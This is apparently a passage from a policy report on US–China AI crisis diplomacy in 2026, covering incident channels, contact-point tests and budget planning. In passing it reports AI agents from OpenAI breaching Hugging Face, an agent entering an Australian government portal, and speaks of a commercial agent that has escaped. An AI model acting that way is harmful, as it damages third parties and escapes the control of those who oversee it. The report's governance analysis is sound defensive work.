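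The UN's two main meetings on AI relied on existing institutions. The General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, so its July meeting in Geneva was already scheduled before the Hugging Face breach. A wide range of states could speak there. The Security Council, which held a briefing on AI, can meet at short notice and, unlike the Dialogue, can adopt binding decisions. But a briefing only informs the Council's members, and China and the United States can each veto a resolution.

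| Response | Text | Institution | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | None made public | The trade consultations | Bessent and He |
| UN Global Dialogue | None designed for a crisis | Created in 2025 | National delegations |
| Security Council briefing | None needed for a briefing | The Council | Permanent missions in New York |
| Carolina Principles | Prepared by the United States | The G20 | Ministers |
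| Proposals to pace AI | Draft treaties without a government sponsor | None with the task | Company staff and researchers |

The two main rivals agreed to something new only in the first case, through senior officials who were already meeting about tariffs and farm goods.

### Did the shock or the earlier talks produce the result?

The argument that the shock brought Washington back to the subject rests mostly on timing. The Trump administration had let the dialogue lapse, and Sullivan said in May that its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks", after Mythos. The channel followed the July breaches. The earlier talks don't explain why Washington returned when it did.

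The earlier talks arguably helped because officials already had ideas to work from. At Woodside, both governments had considered an emergency line, and in Peru they learned that they could make a joint announcement on AI. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions extends the one from Peru. But the Geneva talks left bad feelings, and the 2026 talks ran through the Treasury and the trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called September's session the first AI dialogue, despite the earlier one in Geneva.

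A third possibility is that the calendar did much of the work, because leaders want results to announce when they meet.

| Date and place | Recent AI shock | Leaders met? | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | ChatGPT, a year earlier | Yes | Approval for further talks |
| 2024, Geneva | None comparable | No | None |
| November 2024, Peru | None comparable | Yes | Understanding on nuclear command |
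| May 2026, Beijing | Alarm over Mythos | Yes | Nothing in the reported results |
| September 2026, Washington | Breaches by AI agents | Yes | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Attacks using ARTEX | Yes | Oral understanding on military AI |

The only round without the leaders was the clearest failure. Peru produced a result without a shock, while no result was reported from Beijing despite one. Six meetings are too few for firm conclusions, and officials may schedule a summit only when they expect something to announce. Still, the table gives some support to all three explanations and makes it hard to attribute the results to shocks alone.

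Better evidence would come from four places:

- *The drafts.* If the September papers reused wording from 2023 or 2024, the earlier talks saved time.
- *The delegations.* A list of names would show how many people had been in Geneva or in the unofficial dialogues.
- *The instructions.* If the White House told its negotiators to seek a channel before 16 July, the Hugging Face breach did not cause the decision.
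- *Other pairs of countries.* Governments that faced the same incidents without earlier talks offer a comparison. If they agreed on channels just as fast, earlier talks mattered little.

The first of these would be quite informative. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the earlier talks sped up the agreement, and expects to find reused wording with a probability of 60% if they did and 10% if they did not. Finding reused wording would raise the chance that the talks helped from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%. Finding none would lower it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 31%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a government should keep its drafts and let a historian or an auditor read them.

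On present evidence, the most likely account is that the shocks brought Washington back, the earlier talks supplied a familiar idea, and the trade contacts and summit date made a quick announcement possible. Nobody seems to have had an agreed text ready, which would explain why the announcement was so thin. For a planner, this favours standing work through existing contacts on other issues. It may take less effort to have an official who already meets the other side keep an AI text ready than to build a separate forum.

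Existing talks between the American and Chinese militaries could also take up AI. Officers from the two countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. These talks are held regularly between people who know each other, though Beijing has cancelled some before. Adding AI to their agenda would make an AI accident look like a military matter, so they are better suited to problems with weapons and nuclear command than to a commercial agent that has escaped.

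### A task list for the next opening

The list below is for a foreign ministry or an AI security institute that wants to use an opening. The periods are approximate, and the middle one matches the ten weeks between Hugging Face's disclosure and the September agreement.

| When | Task | Reason from the 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Call the other government through any senior contact that already works | The trade negotiators had a working relationship, and the AI dialogue had lapsed |
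| Days 1–2 | Send a short notice that separates known facts from guesses | An accident can look like an attack |
| Days 3–7 | Offer a technical briefing and answer questions | The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to open the talks with one on Hugging Face |
| Days 3–7 | Find the next leaders' meeting and plan backwards from it | The announced results came from leaders' meetings |
| Weeks 2–4 | Cut the draft to one page with a trigger, an office, a time limit and a form | Negotiators reportedly ran short of time in September |
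| Weeks 2–4 | Move chips and the copying of models to a separate agenda | Export controls took over the Geneva talks |
| Weeks 5–10 | Ask for the largest step that both leaders might accept, and keep the rest in reserve | Bessent rejected a pause, but his government accepted a channel |
| Weeks 5–10 | Publish one text with the same terms and dates in both languages | The two lists differed on the name and on when to meet |
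| Months 3–4 | Exchange a first message and announce that it arrived | By mid-November no one had said publicly whether the channel worked |
| Months 3–6 | Put oral promises in writing | The Shenzhen understanding was in no written statement |
| Months 3–12 | Pass domestic reporting rules | Governments cannot pass on what companies do not tell them |
| Months 3–12 | Give the dialogue permanent staff and a written handover | The Biden team's advice did not keep it alive |
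| Months 6–12 | Offer the same form to other countries | An American agent got into an Australian government portal |

Before an incident, a ministry can write the one-page draft, translate the form and list the coming summits. It should also decide who may shorten the draft, because a minister's staff may have only an evening to do it. In the first two days after an incident, the person who calls the other government needs permission to admit that the ministry does not yet know the cause. Otherwise, lawyers and press officers may delay the notice until that government has read about the incident in the news.

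Some openings will come when no leaders' meeting is expected. The officials in charge could then aim for an exchange of letters between two agencies, which needs less political attention and can become part of a summit text later. If the other government does not answer, they should send the notice anyway, record when they sent it, and ask a neutral country to pass it on. Even an unanswered notice can give the other side facts it would otherwise have to guess.

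## Testing readiness and changing the split

One test message would show whether a warning can get through the new US–China incident channel. Planners can test most contacts, forms and drafts similarly before a crisis. These tests catch failures early, but they cannot show that a working channel or an up-to-date draft would lead to an agreement.

### Five measures of readiness

The targets below are starting points, and a planner should adjust them after the first year of results.

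| Measure | How to collect it | First target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a counterpart | Send a test message each month at an unannounced hour and record when a person replies | Half of replies within two hours, all within a day | The person who replies may have no authority to act |
| Share of named contacts still in post | Check the list with each ministry every six months | 90% | A contact can keep the job but lose access to the minister |
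| Age of the last draft revision | Record the date and what changed | Under 12 months | Someone can update the date without rethinking the text |
| Exercise findings closed | Keep a register, and count a repair only when it passes a second test | Two-thirds within a year | Organisers may record only easy faults |
| Notifications made under a CBM | Compare notices with a public list of incidents that met the agreed threshold | Half of those incidents | The public list may miss cases |

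Notifications should be compared with the public list of incidents because a raw count is ambiguous. A government that sends four notices in a year may have reported every incident or hidden most of them. If the public list contains ten incidents above the threshold, the government reported 40% of them. The planner should also record how many notices arrived before the incident was in the news, since later notices gave no warning.

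For exercise findings, the two-thirds target is well above the 36% that Britain had reached after Exercise Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived.

Metrics that are easy to meet can make a programme look better than it is. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states and 16 confidence-building measures for cyberspace. In a review of the measures' first ten years, the OSCE reports that the share of states implementing them rose from 61% in 2015 to 98% in 2022, but it counts any state that has carried out at least one. All but one of the states have named a contact for cyber incidents. But in *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, which describes a project to improve this network of contacts, the OSCE says the network has "significant untapped potential".

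Some benefits of standing work are hard to count. interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a comparison of six international organisations, cautions against judging CBMs only by their concrete outputs, because regular dialogue can itself build trust. A planner can still look for evidence of this by asking officials once a year to name a decision in which they used a foreign contact, then asking the contact whether they remember it the same way. Tonga's delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026 that, after an attack on the country's health system, existing relationships brought rapid help and led to a joint public statement with Australia and New Zealand about who was responsible. The speech is in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. It is one government's account, given in support of CBMs, but it describes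 a real emergency.

### How the UN tests its cyber contacts

The UN's Global Points of Contact Directory lists diplomats and technical specialists whom other states can contact about a cyber incident. A UN expert group first mentioned national contacts in 2013, states agreed to create the directory in 2022, and it opened in May 2024 (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By October 2025, more than 120 countries had named contacts (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025).

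Lists like this go out of date, and UNIDIR (2023) found that a few of the secretariats that keep them run "ping tests" to measure how long contacts take to reply. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) does this every six months without announcing the date. It emails every contact and asks for a reply within 48 hours. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) carries UNODA's results for its second test, on 10 December 2024:

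| Result | Contacts | Share of the 281 registered |
|---|---|---|
| Replied within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Replied late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not reply | 67 | 24% |
| Missing from the published breakdown | 13 | 5% |

Of the 112 registered states, every contact replied in 46, some replied in another 46, and none replied in 20. The 92 states with at least one reply were 82% of those registered, but only 48% of the UN's 193 members. UNODA apologised for testing so close to Christmas, although a real incident could happen then too. It also wrote to the diplomatic missions of contacts who had not replied to ask for any corrections, without censuring anyone.

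An AI channel needs a much shorter deadline. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July, so an official who replied after 48 hours would have missed most of the attack. The deadline also has to stay the same across tests if planners want to compare them. The UN record is unclear on this point because Dominioni gives the limit in the first test as 24 hours, while UNODA described a 48-hour limit.

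Two tests a year show little about how reliable any one contact is. Someone who answers only half of all messages has a one in four chance of passing both. With monthly tests, the chance of passing all twelve is one in 4,096. However, an unexpected message on a crisis line could alarm a rival, so the two governments should agree beforehand to hold tests and on how to label them, leaving only the timing unannounced.

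A prompt reply is also only a first step. At the July 2026 meeting, Argentina's delegate argued that the directory's success depends on states trusting it enough to use it in an emergency, and that ping tests alone will not build that trust. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that in small administrations the same few officials run several such channels, so they need to know what each one is for and what will happen when they use it. The OSCE's communication checks go further than a ping, ranging from simple questions to scenarios that contacts from different countries must solve together. A test of an AI contact point could likewise require the duty officer to find out whether a named model is still running, which would show whether the officer can get an answer from a company.

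### The IAEA's exercises

The IAEA tests the two Chernobyl conventions with its Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, which it runs at three levels.

| Level | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ConvEx-1 | Whether contact points that should be available at all hours respond, and how fast | — |
| ConvEx-2 | Procedures for exchanging information and arranging help | March 2021: 18 states requested help, and 29 states and five organisations played the helpers |
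| ConvEx-3 | The whole international response to a severe emergency | June 2025: a 36-hour simulated accident at a Romanian power plant, with more than 75 countries |

The IAEA's exercises set a time limit for making contact, and the agency also uses them to confirm the registered details. Its public announcements focus on how many countries took part, which shows that governments take the exercises seriously but not how quickly their officials answered. UNODA's count of contacts who didn't reply is more useful to a planner, because each one is a fault that someone can fix.

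The IAEA holds its largest exercises only every three to five years (IAEA, 2025) and uses simpler tests to check the parts separately, an approach worth copying. Two governments with an AI channel could exchange a test message every month, hold a half-day tabletop exercise every year, and include ministers every third year. They should also set the date of the review meeting before each exercise. After ConvEx-3 in 2005, representatives of the national authorities discussed the draft report's findings that July, according to an IAEA document.

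### Signposts for changing the split

Readiness measures show whether the work is effective, but a planner also needs to notice when the reasons for the split have changed. Planners can do this with signposts, which are conditions they choose to watch. They set a threshold for each signpost and review the plan when events cross it. This method comes from adaptive planning, which Mengesha and colleagues call "monitor-and-adapt" and which governments have used for Dutch flood protection and US defence. Without such a process, Mengesha and colleagues expect governments to react to whichever risk has their attention at the time.

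The planner should write down the direction of each change along with its threshold, because after a crisis people will have projects to defend and can use almost any event to argue for more of what they already do. The thresholds here are suggestions.

| Signpost | Threshold | Direction | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline forecasts shorten | Two of three chosen forecasts move two years closer and stay there for six months | Towards crisis preparation, and towards quicker projects of both kinds | Did the forecasters change their definitions? |
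| Forecasts lengthen, or a pause begins | The same shift in reverse, or a pause that inspectors can confirm | Towards standing work | How long will the pause last? |
| A crisis opens no window | Six months after serious harm to several major powers, no government has proposed an agreement | Towards standing work | Did governments want a text and lack one? If so, the money should move the other way |
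| A window opens | Rival governments start negotiating limits on AI after a shock | Towards crisis preparation | Had they already planned the talks? |
| A channel goes unanswered | Three messages in a row get no reply within a day | None at first. If the silence is deliberate, towards crisis preparation and contacts through third countries | Is the number right, and may the duty officer answer? |
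| A standing project falls behind | Its first usable result is a year late | Towards crisis preparation | Would a smaller version be ready sooner? |
| States sign an agreement | Signature | Towards standing work, to carry it out | Which dangers does the agreement leave out? |

An unanswered channel is the hardest case because officials who cannot reach each other will struggle both to build confidence and to negotiate in a crisis. Repairing the channel should therefore come before any change in the split, with money from the shared groundwork budget. The long decline in NORSAR's grant suggests that funders may wrongly conclude the job is finished once an agreement is signed.

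The allocation model gives a rough idea of how much one event should shift the budget. It started from no windows in four years, or an estimated 0.125 a year. A fifth year without one lowers the estimate to 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the best share for standing work rises from 49% to 57% with the short deadline and from 76% to 79% with the long one. If a window opens in the fifth year instead, the estimate rises to 1.5/5 = 0.3. The best standing share then falls to 24% with the short deadline, about half its earlier level, and to 67% with the long one. The formula is working correctly, but an estimate based on so few events will swing like this whenever a window opens, and a planner should not rebuild a programme each time.

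### Panic and neglect

Public-health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect in pandemic funding, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and cut the money once fear fades. In the United States, annual federal grants for hospital preparedness fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020, a drop of nearly half even before adjusting for inflation. In March 2020 Congress passed a first emergency package for COVID-19 worth $8.3 billion, about 30 times that year's hospital grants. The package also paid for vaccines and much else, and nobody can say how much of it steadier funding would have saved. But emergency money comes too late to provide years of training.

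AI budgets could easily go the same way. The breaches of 2026 brought attention to the field, but that attention might fade if 2028 is quiet. Crisis preparation is an obvious target for cuts in quiet years because nobody has used it. Standing work is more at risk just after a shock, when ministers want everyone working on the emergency.

Setting a minimum share of effort for each kind of work protects it from both moods, with little loss of value. In the allocation model, a 25% minimum for each kind loses only 6% of the possible value even if the best share for one kind turns out to be 3%. If the best share is 20%, the loss is about 0.2%.

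However, a percentage does not protect against a cut in the whole budget, because a quarter of a very small budget may not pay for even one duty officer. The planner should therefore also set a minimum in posts and tasks, such as two people to maintain the contacts and a lawyer who revises the drafts every year. If the budget can't cover both minimums, it is better to hand one of them to another funder than to run both badly.

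Money released by a trigger can help in a crisis if the trigger works. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included insurance that paid out when an outbreak met fixed conditions. The insurance did not pay for the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people, because too few of them died in a second country. For COVID-19 it paid about $196 million in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. Investors needed precise conditions to price the risk, but those conditions delayed payment.

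A ministry with its own reserve has no investors to satisfy, so it can release the money in stages. A named official might spend $100,000 of a $1 million reserve on the first day for travel, translation and technical advice. The ministry could release the rest without a new budget request once another government agrees to talk. A finance ministry may see an untouched reserve as spare cash, so the rules should specify in advance what happens to unspent money. For example, it could go to new drafts and exercises after three years.

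Planners can also save some of the money they receive during a crisis. If they spend all of a one-off $3 million grant on new staff, those jobs will end when the money runs out. Spending $1 million to set up a network would leave $400,000 a year to run it for the next five years. Funders would have to allow this, but many require recipients to spend emergency money quickly.

### Revising without breaking continuity

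Frequent changes to the split can do as much damage as neglect. If each annual review has a 20% chance of cancelling a project, a six-year project has only a 26% chance of surviving (0.8⁶). With a 5% yearly risk, that chance rises to 74%. Foreign counterparts will also notice the cancellations, and may stop sending their best people to meetings that could end next year.

The UN directory took 11 years to go from a line in a report to a working list. Dominioni attributes the later progress partly to an early focus on one feasible measure. Once states had accepted the directory, they found it easier to agree on tests and exercises for it than on separate new measures. Several delegations later resisted adding to the eight CBMs already agreed, warning that a longer list of unimplemented measures would weaken the rest. Canada's delegate had made a similar case in December 2024, comparing the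 work to a group run in which the runners gather their strength at each checkpoint before going on (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2024).

A planner can keep the plan responsive by revising only part of it. Contracts for the people who maintain relationships could last three years or more, with an overlap when one person replaces another. The yearly review would cover the remaining money and move the split by at most ten percentage points. This limit sacrifices little, since in the short-deadline example above, a planner who stayed at 49% for a year when the best share had fallen to 24% would lose only about 3% of the possible value. The limit should not apply to the reserve, which has to move within days, or to a project that has clearly become useless.

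A dialogue that has met for eight years will have loyal participants, who can always excuse a lack of results by saying that trust takes time. Besides requiring early results, funders should therefore set a written condition for ending each standing project, such as two years in which no official has used anything it produced. Someone who works on neither confidence-building nor crisis preparation should decide whether the project has met that condition.
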